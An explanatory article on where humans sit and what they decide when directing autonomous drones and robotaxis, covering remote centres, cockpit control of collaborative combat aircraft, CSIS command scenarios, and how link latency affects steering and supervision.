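# Remote and onboard human control of autonomous drones

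## Where the human sits and what the human controls

An autonomous drone is an aircraft that can fly without a crew and whose software does some or all of the flying. Some of the people who direct it work in a control centre, a place away from the aircraft from which staff direct or assist one or more machines. Each operator there has a control station, a workstation with its own displays and controls. Others work on the ground where the drone is flying, in a crewed aircraft that flies with it, or inside the drone if it has room for a person.

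*Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's overview of the field's human-factors problems, describes drones ranging from craft the size of insects to the Global Hawk, a 6,700 kg jet for long flights at high altitude. Civil uses include pipeline inspection, mapping, farming and wildfire monitoring, and armed forces use drones to gather intelligence and strike targets.

Arguments about who should control these aircraft tend to confuse where a person is with what that person decides. Location doesn't determine the degree of control, although "remote" suggests loose control and "onboard" suggests tight control. A person thousands of miles away may have to approve every shot, and a person in the cabin may have no authority over any decision.

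### From motherships to collaborative combat aircraft

Military aviation has already tried most of the possible arrangements. Penney's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (2022) begins its American history with the Kettering Bug of 1918, a small biplane that cut its engine after a preset number of revolutions and fell on its target. Nobody could direct it after launch. In Operation Aphrodite, late in the Second World War, a pilot and an engineer took off in a worn-out bomber full of explosives, then bailed out at about 2,000 feet and left the crew of a second bomber, the "mothership", to fly it by radio. None of these missions destroyed its intended target. Motherships did better in 1946, when their crews steered bombers and fighters through the radioactive clouds of nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Firebee family of reconnaissance drones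 flew nearly 3,500 sorties over North Vietnam between 1964 and 1975, mostly on programmed routes, and operators could not see the photographs until the aircraft returned. The Predator sent back live video, and a satellite link later let crews hundreds or thousands of miles away fly it and fire its missiles. Penney identifies two drawbacks, a heavy demand for staff and a dependence on satellites that an enemy could attack. Collaborative combat aircraft, which are semi-autonomous drones that work with crewed fighters, are meant to reduce both. By Penney's definition they still need human interaction to carry out a mission, so part of the control returns to a nearby cockpit, roughly where the mothership crews had it.

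### What the human decides

The oldest form of remote work is direct remote control, or teleoperation, in which a person continuously steers or flies the machine from a distance, as a hobbyist does with a radio-controlled aeroplane. It suits short distances. A satellite link delays both the picture sent to the operator and the commands sent back, so an aircraft that depended on constant corrections would be hard to keep steady. It also could not survive a break in the link. For these reasons, Hobbs writes, virtually all remotely piloted aircraft carry some automation, and the pilot becomes a supervisor.

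Supervisory control means that the operator sets goals and limits for a machine that steers itself, and steps in when needed. Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people manage automation, contrasts it with manual control in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the record of a workshop session. She explains that in supervisory control a computer mediates the task at some point, whereas in manual control the operator acts on it directly. For example, Hobbs quotes a remote pilot whose aircraft turned the wrong way when ordered into a holding pattern. The pilot overrode it and ordered the hold again, but the aircraft made the same wrong turn, and the pilot managed to redirect it at the second attempt. The pilot was in charge throughout without ever flying the aircraft by hand.

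Remote assistance gives the human less control. The machine keeps driving or flying, and the human responds to its requests for information or suggests a path. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, describes this arrangement in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. When a truck encounters something odd, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who supplies information or advice. The truck's software acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so, and the specialist cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck.

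By design, a supervisor can overrule the software, but a remote assistant only offers advice that the software can reject. Yet advice that the software accepts can determine what the vehicle does as surely as a command. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report critical of the industry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a robotaxi run by Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis. The car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

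### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms, familiar from debates over weapons, describes how much depends on the person's decision. A person is *in the loop* when the machine does not act until that person decides. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or redirect it. A person is *out of the loop* when they have no part in the machine's action.

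These terms cause confusion, partly because engineers use them differently. Hobbs contrasts a supervisor with a "human-in-the-loop" controller, who flies by hand, moment to moment. By that standard, a pilot who lets the autopilot hold the altitude is not in the loop, even if the aircraft cannot fire a missile without the pilot's order. In US military usage, a weapon with a person on the loop is still an autonomous weapon. The definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any system that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, and it expressly includes operator-supervised systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous"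 interchangeably, and that the confusion could lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are more useful when applied to single decisions than to whole machines. Cummings told the workshop that a single mission involves several levels of automation, which differ by task and phase of flight. Within the same minute, a Predator crew can be on the loop for holding altitude and in the loop for firing.

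If location and role are separate questions, every role should turn up both far away and aboard. It does:

| | At a distance | Aboard |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A Predator crew fires a missile over a satellite link | A pilot flies an aircraft by hand |
| **On the loop** | A remote pilot watches a drone fly a holding pattern and can override it | A test driver watches a self-driving car and can take over |
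| **Out of the loop** | A Firebee crew waits for the drone to finish its programmed route | A robotaxi passenger rides to the chosen destination |

People in the same vehicle can have different control over it, and road law defines these roles most clearly. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules for self-driving cars, defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle. A passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but does not monitor or drive it. An autonomous-vehicle test driver may sit in the same car. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists the test driver's duties as watching the road, the car's steering and braking, and the automated system's responses, and taking over immediately when necessary. The rules also distinguish a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time, from a remote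 assistant, who gives advice or revised goals but does not drive.

Weapons policy also treats where the human sits and what the human controls as separate questions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous functions on armed platforms whether people operate them remotely or from aboard. The edition it replaced allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons aboard crewed platforms to defend them against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. The people on such a platform are aboard with the weapon, but they supervise it without approving each shot.

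An airliner could switch from onboard to remote control in mid-flight. Hobbs considers systems that would let a crew on the ground take over if the pilots became incapacitated or acted maliciously. Once control passed to the ground, he notes, the airliner would become a remotely piloted aircraft with passengers in it, though its original pilots would still be on board.

### Three kinds of presence

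"On the spot" covers three situations that have less in common than the phrase suggests.

A person can ride aboard the machine and take over if the automation goes wrong, as a safety pilot does in an aircraft under test and a safety monitor does in a robotaxi. Regulators like this arrangement for new technology. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that, under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, manufacturers must first test with a safety driver for 50,000 miles for a light vehicle or 500,000 miles for a heavy one. They must then repeat the distance without the safety driver before they can apply for commercial deployment. The arrangement makes no sense for many military drones, which armed forces built for missions that were too long, too contaminated or too dangerous for a crew.

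A person can also control the drone from a separate, crewed aircraft flying with it. The mothership was used this way, and planners envision the same arrangement for fighter pilots with collaborative combat aircraft. The pilot is near the action and shares much of its danger, but must also fly their own aircraft and can control the drone only by radio.

Third, the operator can stand on the ground at the scene. Most people who have flown a small camera drone have done this, and US rules allow lightweight drones to fly near the ground within the pilot's sight. The operator can see the aircraft but, like the fighter pilot, still commands it by radio.

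### Once round the control loop

The easiest way to see what changes with the human's position is to trace one decision through the full control loop. For example, a drone may be flying over a wildfire while its operator sits in a distant control centre.

1. **Sensor.** The drone's camera films smoke drifting across its path.
2. **Downlink.** A radio link carries the picture to the control station, through a ground antenna if one is within line of sight and through a satellite if not.
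3. **Display.** The picture appears on the operator's screen.
4. **Human decision.** The operator decides to send the drone round the smoke.
5. **Uplink.** A command travels back by radio.
6. **Action.** The drone turns, the camera films a new scene, and the circuit starts again.

Steps 2 and 5 together delay the visible result of a command by about a fifth of a second through a nearby antenna and by a second or more through a satellite, according to Hobbs's figures. If either link fails, the drone follows a procedure that its operator programmed in advance.

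Moving the person closer removes some of these steps.

| Where the person is | Steps that drop out | Radio links that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Distant control centre | None | Downlink and uplink |
| Crewed aircraft flying with the drone | Sensor, downlink and display, for whatever the crew can see directly | Uplink, and downlink for everything else |
| Ground at the scene | Sensor, downlink and display, for whatever the operator can see directly | Uplink, and downlink for everything else |
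| Aboard the same machine | Downlink and uplink | None |

The two middle rows look the same in the table but differ in practice. An operator in a field can usually keep a small drone in view. Hobbs gives the example of a hobbyist, whose commands still arrive late but who sees the aircraft respond in real time. A fighter pilot's drones may be well out of sight, in which case every step remains and only the links are shorter. Even when either of them can see the drone, sight shows only what it is doing, not what its camera or radar has picked up. An operator on the ground who steers by the drone's camera relies on the downlink and display again.

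Only a person aboard the machine can control it without a communication link. The cockpit may still have displays, but wires or cables inside the aircraft replace the radio. Hobbs observes that a pilot on board cannot accidentally disconnect the cockpit from the rest of the aircraft, whereas a remote pilot can do the equivalent by choosing the wrong frequency or flying the aircraft behind a hill. Being aboard gives this advantage only to people with working controls, which excludes a robotaxi passenger who cannot steer.

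### Why robotaxis serve as comparison cases

Remote staff for robotaxis face much the same problems as drone crews. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*, Cummings says robotaxi companies are repeating mistakes the US military made in its early years with drones, including delayed communications, confusing controls, uneven workload, poor training and weak plans for emergencies.

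Robotaxis and driverless trucks are also easier to study, because the companies that run them have had to answer questions in public. Penney could say little about the US Air Force programme that was shaping collaborative combat aircraft, because its details were secret. In February 2026 Senator Markey wrote to seven of the robotaxi and truck companies about their remote staff, and their replies describe several of the roles above in some detail. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and that they answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla gives its staff the most control. As a last resort, they may take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and drive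 it directly at up to 10 mph.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff step in, the figure that would best show how much the cars depend on them. Waymo wrote that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, but gave no count. The companies mostly supplied their own accounts of their systems, in reply to a senator who suspects them of overstating their cars' autonomy.

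The comparison with Aurora's trucks is also limited because a fixed-wing drone that loses its operator has to keep flying until it can land. A truck can pull off the freeway and wait if nobody answers its request for help.

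## Three views on where control should sit

Most arguments about who should direct an autonomous drone take one of three positions. Some people want control in a distant centre. Others want it with an operator on site, whether aboard, alongside or on the ground. A third group would leave most of the work to the drone and pass command to whoever is best placed for the mission.

Few large organisations take the same view for every aircraft they fly. The US Air Force runs long drone missions from centres far from the war, tests control from fighter cockpits, and works with companies whose software would need little direction from people in either place.

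### Keep control in a distant centre

An air force can lose a drone without losing a crew, and if the operators work far enough away, the mission does not endanger them either. A fighter pilot directing a drone from a few miles away may be within range of the missiles that threaten it, while a Predator crew on another continent is not. Joslin notes in *Remote control* that a crash can still injure or kill people on the ground, which is why aviation authorities restrict drone flights over people. But a commander who has to send an aircraft into heavily defended airspace has a strong reason to keep every operator out of it.

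The US Air Force once seemed ready to base its future on this arrangement. The Global Hawk and the Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, had proved useful in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2009 the service said it was training more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) cites that announcement and a 2015 prediction by Ray Mabus, then Secretary of the Navy, that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed fighter his department would ever buy or fly.

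Longer-range missiles have since given planners another reason to keep people back. In May 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, members of the House Armed Services Committee wrote that Chinese weapons would probably make it risky to launch collaborative combat aircraft from the island chain nearest China. The drones might instead need the range to deploy themselves from the continental United States. The members did not say who should command the drones. But a drone crossing the Pacific by itself would spend much of the flight with no fighter nearby, so anyone supervising it on the way would have to do so from a distance.

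Remote control also lets a mission outlast one crew's stamina. A pilot in a cockpit has to stay until the aircraft lands, but a control centre can change operators while the drone is flying. This matters most on the long surveillance missions for which the Air Force uses the Predator family and the Global Hawk. Waymo similarly says it employs remote staff both in the United States and abroad to keep its robotaxi service running day and night. Ground operators can also control drones that are intended to be commanded by fighter pilots. In a test that Military Times (2026) reported in February, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, one of the two prototypes for the Air Force's first collaborative combat aircraft, followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours.

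A control centre can employ specialists who are needed too rarely to justify assigning one to each vehicle. Members of Waymo's US-based Event Response Team are certified for harder work than answering the usual requests from cars, such as coordinating with police and fire crews and managing what happens after a collision. Few trips need such a person, so a small pool can serve a large fleet. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies by one of its researchers and three serving colonels, applies the same reasoning to combat drones. It warns against dismissing the economies of scale of central control "due to the lure of the fighter pilot".

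CSIS also argues that a command centre has a wider view than the leader of any one mission. For example, a squadron of F-35s and its drones might be hunting enemy aircraft when the centre learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. If the centre can command the drones separately from the flight leader, it can send them to defend the support aircraft while the F-35s continue the hunt at greater risk. The flight leader might not know about the threat and, even if told, would have little reason to volunteer the drones.

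The same study cites the history of air campaigns in support of central control. In the Korean War the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps ran their aircraft under divided commands, and rivalry and poor communication hampered joint operations. Later reforms gave one commander responsibility for the joint air campaign and produced the air tasking order, a plan that assigns aircraft to missions. CSIS judges that this system worked very well in the 1991 Gulf War. Staff in command centres already choose targets, work out how many aircraft and weapons each one needs, and assess the results. If they also commanded the drones, they could change a drone's orders as soon as their assessment changed, without going through a pilot.

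Another argument for remote control is that it could stop the rare pilot who means harm. Joslin generally stresses the drawbacks of remote pilots, but makes an exception for cases such as the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. A takeover from the ground might conceivably have prevented the crash.

Waymo defends keeping its human staff remote on different grounds. The car does all the driving, and the title of Waymo's own account describes the staff's role as "advice, not control". Waymo therefore argues that the usual objection to remote control, that nobody can steer well through a delayed picture, does not apply. It reports a median one-way delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds, depending on where the staff work, but its case does not rest on speed, because the car is still driving if an answer comes late.

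Some observers have compared Waymo's staff to airline dispatchers. The former US Navy fighter pilot who wrote Waymo's account rejects the comparison, because dispatchers monitor a flight's weather, route and mechanical condition from start to finish, while Waymo's staff respond only when a car sends a request. Waymo presents this as a strength, since a car that needed constant watching would still depend on a human driver.

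The Air Force and Waymo therefore give remote staff very different amounts of authority. A Predator cannot fire until its crew decides to, while a Waymo car does not have to follow its staff's suggestions. Both arrangements let crews relieve each other, pool specialists and keep staff away from danger. But the commander's wide view is much less useful if the people who have it can only make suggestions.

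### Put an operator on the spot

One proposal for airliners would keep one pilot aboard and station another on the ground, who would take over if the pilot aboard collapsed or stopped doing the job and who might cover several aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, has objected in a white paper on single-pilot flying. Joslin reports that one of ALPA's main concerns is that a remote pilot lacks the full situational awareness that a pilot aboard has and that a remote pilot needs to fly and land the aircraft safely. Situational awareness means perceiving what is around the aircraft, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

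According to Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, today's control stations mostly supply pictures, with a limited field of view, and a few sounds and warnings. A pilot in the cockpit also feels the airframe vibrate, hears the engine and the rain, and smells smoke, without anyone having to decide in advance that these sensations were worth transmitting. ALPA's claim may still be right, but it is worth checking because ALPA has an interest in the outcome, since single-pilot airliners would need fewer of its members in cockpits.

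The pilot aboard has a personal stake as well, since a crash that kills the passengers will probably kill the pilot too.

ALPA's argument applies most fully to a person inside the aircraft being controlled. A fighter pilot controlling a drone by radio cannot feel its engine, but has first-hand knowledge of the fight around both aircraft and can change the plan without asking anyone. The US Army's 1986 field manual, which CSIS quotes, makes the general case that "over centralization slows action and leads to inertia". By the time a centre has learned that the enemy has more aircraft than expected, considered its options and sent new orders, the pilot may already have had to act.

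Moscioni holds this view and has done the job in question as a pilot of the EA-18G Growler, the Navy's electronic-warfare jet. He argues that drones will serve as fighter pilots' wingmen and will not replace them any time soon. He cites the Air Force's March 2025 announcement of the F-47, a new crewed fighter, as evidence that the predictions of 2009 and 2015 were premature. He says pilots gain situational awareness from the drones' sensors and have fewer tasks to juggle. He also quotes DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which expects a single pilot to become more lethal by directing several drones "from within a manned aircraft". He recommends, among other things, that the United States keep flying crewed military aircraft through the end of the century.

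In 2025, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, Air Force pilots flying an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, semi-autonomous jet drones, in an air combat training scenario. Hodges, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory's public affairs office in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, says the flight reduced the pilots' workload and improved their awareness. She adds that such drones can take on high-risk work while operators keep "strategic and ethical oversight". General Ken Wilsbach, who then led the Air Force's combat command, praised the exercise as a demanding evaluation driven by the people who would use the system. The account is an official announcement that gives no measurements of workload or awareness and does not describe what the pilots told the drones to do.

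Unlike an F-15E pilot, an F-22 pilot has no second crew member to share the work, so a test with an F-22 is more informative. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger over a test range in Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The Avenger is a General Atomics jet that has stood in for collaborative combat aircraft in tests for more than five years. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, described the flight as a breakthrough in which the pilot of a single-seat aircraft commands drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". The two aircraft flew together again in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Army Recognition reports that the tasks included a combat air patrol, in which aircraft guard an area of sky, and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat.

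In the test that General Atomics announced on 27 May 2026, an F-35 on the ground took the place of the F-22. Its pilot sat in the cockpit and entered commands on a tablet, and a satellite in low orbit relayed them to an MQ-20 flying beyond line of sight. The drone's software adjusted its route or manoeuvred as ordered and sent back its location, altitude and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It also passed on tracking data from the position signals that aircraft broadcast, according to the company statement that European Security & Defence (2026) published.

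A pilot who controls a drone from a cockpit is not always near it. The F-35 pilot could not see the drone, had to rely on what the link sent back, and was in no more danger from its flight than an operator in a control centre. The test showed that the tablet, the satellite link and the drone's software could work together, but it could not measure how well a pilot adjusts to a fight while flying in it, which is the main reason for putting control in a fighter. General Atomics nonetheless called the test "the beginning of operational readiness" for collaborative combat aircraft.

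Better evidence came early that October, when an F-22 pilot in flight directed a YFQ-44A Fury, Anduril's prototype of the collaborative combat aircraft. Crewed fighters had flown beside both prototypes during the summer without controlling them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The October flight involved only one drone, whose part the Air Force described in general terms, as dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Even so, the pilot commanded one of the aircraft that the Air Force means to field, rather than a stand-in.

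The US Air Force is also planning its first drone units around control from the cockpit. D'Urso writes that the service will initially pair the drones only with the F-22 and is considering the F-35A and versions of the F-15 and F-16 for later. It wants 500 combat-ready drones by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

### Delegate to the machine and let control move

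None of the pilots in these tests flew the drones by hand. Stassis reports that the F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving high-level directives that the Fury's software turned into actions. People who favour delegation think this division of labour matters more than where the pilot sits.

One view is based on the limits of human attention. CSIS warns that modern aircraft already overwhelm their pilots with information. If drones cannot respond to a changing situation by themselves, the pilots controlling them will have to manage more than the human mind can process, while under physical stress and fear. Controlling drones from a fighter therefore works only if they need very little control. The same is true of a control centre where a few people run many drones.

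DARPA's proposed division, as Moscioni quotes it, leaves the human with the overall strategy, the choice and ranking of targets, and the choice of weapon. The autonomous system handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* explains how the F-35 test put a similar division into practice, in three layers:

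1. In the command layer, a pilot or a mission system aboard the crewed aircraft issues a task that expresses an intent, such as moving to a new position or starting a coordinated manoeuvre.
2. In the autonomy layer, software aboard the drone works out how to do it, within the mission's constraints and using flight-control rules that engineers validated beforehand.
3. The communications layer connects the two, through tactical data links and networks of satellites in low orbit.

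An order to guard a particular stretch of sky, for instance, would leave the turns, speeds and spacing to the drone.

Moscioni gives some reason to think that software can handle its share. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, programs from eight companies fought one another in simulated close-range air combat, and an AI program then decisively beat a highly skilled human pilot. An F-16 modified for research has since made several autonomous test flights. Moscioni also lists remaining obstacles, including pilots' trust in the system, AI errors and delayed responses. A simulated duel between two aircraft is also much simpler than a battle in which the software must tell friend from enemy.

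More recent tests have involved several drones flying together. Shield AI, whose Hivemind software carried out the F-22 pilot's directives in October, claimed another first for the programme within three weeks, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The company said several collaborative combat aircraft had flown in formation and carried out tactics against airborne opponents beyond visual range. Stassis (2026) also reports the flight in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. If drones can coordinate with one another, a person could give one order to the group instead of one to each drone. Shield AI's statement did not give the number or models of the aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, a summary of Defense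 News reporting.

When people give a drone only an intent, it matters less where they are. The MQ-20 took orders from an airborne F-22 in February and, by satellite, from a parked F-35 in the test announced three months later. CSIS concludes that a drone that can take orders from either place does not need a permanent commander, and proposes that the type of mission should decide who commands it.

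CSIS bases its proposal on a tradeoff between *tactical responsiveness*, the ability to adjust quickly when the situation changes, and *operational effectiveness*, which comes from concentrating forces on one objective and keeping their efforts aligned. A pilot in the fight is better placed for responsiveness, and a command centre for effectiveness. CSIS argues for combining them through mission command, a long-standing military principle under which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates use their initiative within them. With drones, software would make some of the decisions left to subordinates.

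CSIS examines the tradeoff using a fictional war in which a coalition that includes the United States is trying to stop an authoritarian state from annexing part of a neighbouring country. After thirty days the armies face each other along a front line, neither side controls the air, and the coalition's planners are considering three air campaigns.

A **counterair** campaign would try to win control of the sky. When fighters go looking for enemy aircraft, CSIS gives pilots most of the control over the drones. In its example, two F-35s each lead four drones, some armed and some carrying jammers. The flight leader learns that there are more enemy aircraft than expected, so she orders the drones to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back to regroup and consult a radar aircraft or the command centre. To do this, she must be able to choose quickly from missions that planners prepared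 beforehand. For defence against incoming aircraft and missiles, CSIS gives control to an air defence commander, in a radar aircraft or on the ground, because the drones must work with ground-based launchers, radars and warships across a large area.

An **interdiction** campaign would attack the enemy's supplies and transport before they reached the front. It depends on careful target selection and close timing between forces, so CSIS assigns control mostly to the command centre. For example, a missile battery on land and a destroyer at sea might fire cruise missiles at the same target. The centre could send drones to protect the missiles from enemy fighters, which would free human pilots for other missions. A crewed fighter leading drones could also escort the missiles, but CSIS prefers the centre because fire must be coordinated across the whole theatre. When the exact location of targets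 is unknown, CSIS gives control to the cockpit instead. It imagines one fighter leading ten drones in the search, with a pilot who can respond to whatever they find.

In a **close air support** campaign, aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops. Conditions on the ground change too fast for a distant planner, and the person who understands them best may be with those troops. Armies already post specialists with forward troops to direct such attacks. CSIS suggests that these controllers could themselves command the drones. In its example, an enemy column breaks out from a beach landing and heads for an airport. Controllers nearby direct drones and other weapons to delay or destroy the column, in support of the local ground commander's plan.

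The best place for control can therefore change within a single campaign, and even for a single drone. In CSIS's earlier example of the threatened support aircraft, control of the drones would pass from a flight leader to a command centre within a day.

These are reasoned scenarios. Nobody flew the missions or compared a pilot's results with a centre's, and CSIS calls for exercises, simulations and war games to find out which arrangements work. In the fictional war, both sides can still support their forces from space and through computer networks after thirty days of fighting, so the scenarios do not cover who should command when a drone cannot reach the centre at all.

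CSIS also says that people will remain "in the loop" on interdiction missions by encoding the rules of engagement. This is a looser use of the term than usual, because someone who writes rules before take-off limits the drone but does not decide each attack.

A more realistic trial was about to begin in December 2026. On 3 December, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that collaborative combat aircraft had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, where they were to operate with crewed fighters in a larger scenario than any before. Flight trackers followed two drones of each type to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida.

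### Six questions on which the views part

The three views disagree about matters of fact as well as about priorities. Six questions separate them.

1. How much does delay matter when the machine flies itself? The case for a nearby operator assumes that some human decisions cannot wait for a long link. Waymo and the supporters of delegation expect delay to matter much less once software does the steering.

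2. What do operators know from a distance and on the spot? ALPA doubts that a remote pilot can know enough about the aircraft. CSIS doubts that a pilot in one fight can know enough about the rest of the war. Both may be right, because different decisions need different knowledge.

3. What happens when the link fails or control changes hands? A distant centre depends on long connections, and so did the F-35 pilot on the ground. Letting control move adds another risk, since each change of commander is a chance for confusion about who is in charge.

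4. How many machines can one person supervise? The economies of a centre depend on a high number. Pilots at Eglin controlled two drones each, while CSIS imagines ten for one fighter. Delegation should raise the limit, but only if the drones rarely need help at the same moment.

5. Who can watch, correct and review the operator? A centre can put a supervisor in the same room. The pilot of a single-seat fighter has nobody alongside, and when software turns a brief order into a long series of actions, a reviewer has to examine the software's choices as well as the pilot's.

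6. Does sharing the danger change the operator's judgement? Supporters of the distant centre count the operator's safety as a plain gain. Joslin suspects that remote pilots take risks they would avoid if they were aboard.

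## How much delay matters when the machine flies itself

One-way latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the operator's display, or between a command and its arrival at the drone. Round-trip latency includes both delays, from the operator's command to the moment the operator first sees its effect. Companies and researchers don't always say which they mean, and a reader who confuses the two can misjudge the delay by a factor of two.

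Delay badly affects people who steer a machine by hand. It matters much less to people who give goals or advice to a machine that steers itself, unless the advice depends on something that may change within seconds.

### Where the time goes

Each leg takes about 100 milliseconds (ms) through a nearby ground antenna. Radio waves cover the distance almost instantly, so most of the delay comes from signal processing at either end, according to Hobbs.

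Satellite links add delay that better electronics cannot remove. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, so a signal needs at least 240 ms to go up and come down. The command and the returning picture each make that journey, so together they take nearly half a second before any processing. A satellite in low orbit, like the one that relayed the F-35 pilot's commands to the MQ-20, cuts the travel time to a small fraction of that.

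Robotaxis mostly use mobile phone networks, whose delays vary. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites tests in American cities in which a 4G network added 82 ms on average, and separate US measurements of up to 358 ms. Cameras, video compression and screens add more delay.

| Part of the delay | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Command to a drone through a nearby antenna | About 100 ms, one-way |
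| Command and returning picture through a nearby antenna | About 200 ms, round trip |
| Command and returning picture through a satellite | 1,000 ms or more, round trip |
| Human reaction to a simple event | 200–500 ms |

The last row applies to everyone, including a pilot in the cockpit.

### Why delay upsets steering

Delays of less than 100 ms can impair tracking, according to Hobbs. In a tracking task, a person makes constant small corrections to keep something on a line, as a driver does to stay in a lane.

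Suppose a drone sways left and right of its course once every two seconds, and the operator's corrections take effect half a second late. When the drone is at the left end of its swing, the operator pushes it to the right. By the time the push takes effect, the drone has returned to the middle and is already moving right, so the push makes the swing bigger. The operator then sees a bigger error and pushes harder.

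Engineers describe this lateness as *phase lag*, which expresses the delay as a part of the full 360-degree cycle:

phase lag = 360° × frequency × delay

The drone in the example swings at 0.5 Hz, or half a cycle per second. A delay of 0.5 seconds gives a phase lag of 360° × 0.5 Hz × 0.5 s = 90°, a quarter of a cycle. At a lag of 180°, a correction meant for the left end of the swing arrives at the right end and pushes the drone further out.

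| Total delay | Lag for a swing every 2 seconds | Lag for a swing every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 36° | 3.6° |
| 0.5 seconds | 90° | 9° |
| 1 second | 180° | 18° |

A satellite delay long enough to make fast corrections useless does little harm to slow ones, such as changes of course or altitude that take many seconds to carry out, so supervisory control can work over a satellite link.

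People who steer through a delay tend to change how they work. In 1963 Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell described how operators of a remotely controlled mechanical hand adapted when its response was delayed. The operators stopped correcting continuously and instead made one small movement at a time, waiting to see the result before making the next. This "move and wait" strategy keeps the machine stable but takes time. If a job needs twenty movements and each result appears a second late, the operator spends an extra twenty seconds waiting. A 2006 experiment with ground robots by Luck and colleagues, summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, fits this pattern. Longer delays made the tasks take longer without significantly worsening the driving.

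The move-and-wait strategy works only if the machine can wait safely, as a hovering quadcopter or a parked car can. It doesn't work for a fixed-wing aircraft a few metres above a runway.

### How far the machine travels first

Delay also means that the machine covers more ground before it responds to a person. A simple estimate of that distance is:

distance = speed × (2 × one-way latency + 0.5 seconds)

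The half-second is the person's reaction time. Someone aboard has no link to wait for, so only the reaction time counts.

| Machine | Where the person is | Time before a response | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | Aboard | 0.5 seconds | 6.7 m |
| Car at 13.4 m/s | Remote, 150 ms one-way | 0.8 seconds | 10.7 m |
| Car at 13.4 m/s | Remote, 250 ms one-way | 1.0 second | 13.4 m |
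| Aircraft at 80 m/s | Aboard | 0.5 seconds | 40 m |
| Aircraft at 80 m/s | Remote, 1 second round trip | 1.5 seconds | 120 m |

The estimate assumes constant speed, equal delay in both directions and a machine that obeys as soon as the command arrives, so it leaves out the extra distance needed to brake or turn. It also assumes that the person is already watching and knows what to do. If someone needs five seconds to make sense of a strange scene, the car travels 67 m in the meantime if they are aboard and about 74 m if they are remote with a one-way latency of 250 ms. The latency adds only a tenth to the distance for a hard decision like this, though it doubles the distance for quick reactions.

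A lower speed can make up for the delay. At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car with a 250 ms one-way latency would travel about 4.5 m before responding, which is less than a car at 30 mph would travel before an alert driver inside responded. Tesla has not disclosed its actual latency.

These distances don't apply when the software reacts by itself. A Waymo brakes for a child in the road without waiting for input from its staff, so their latency adds nothing to its stopping distance. The same is true of a drone that can avoid a collision without a human command.

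### Remote take-offs and landings

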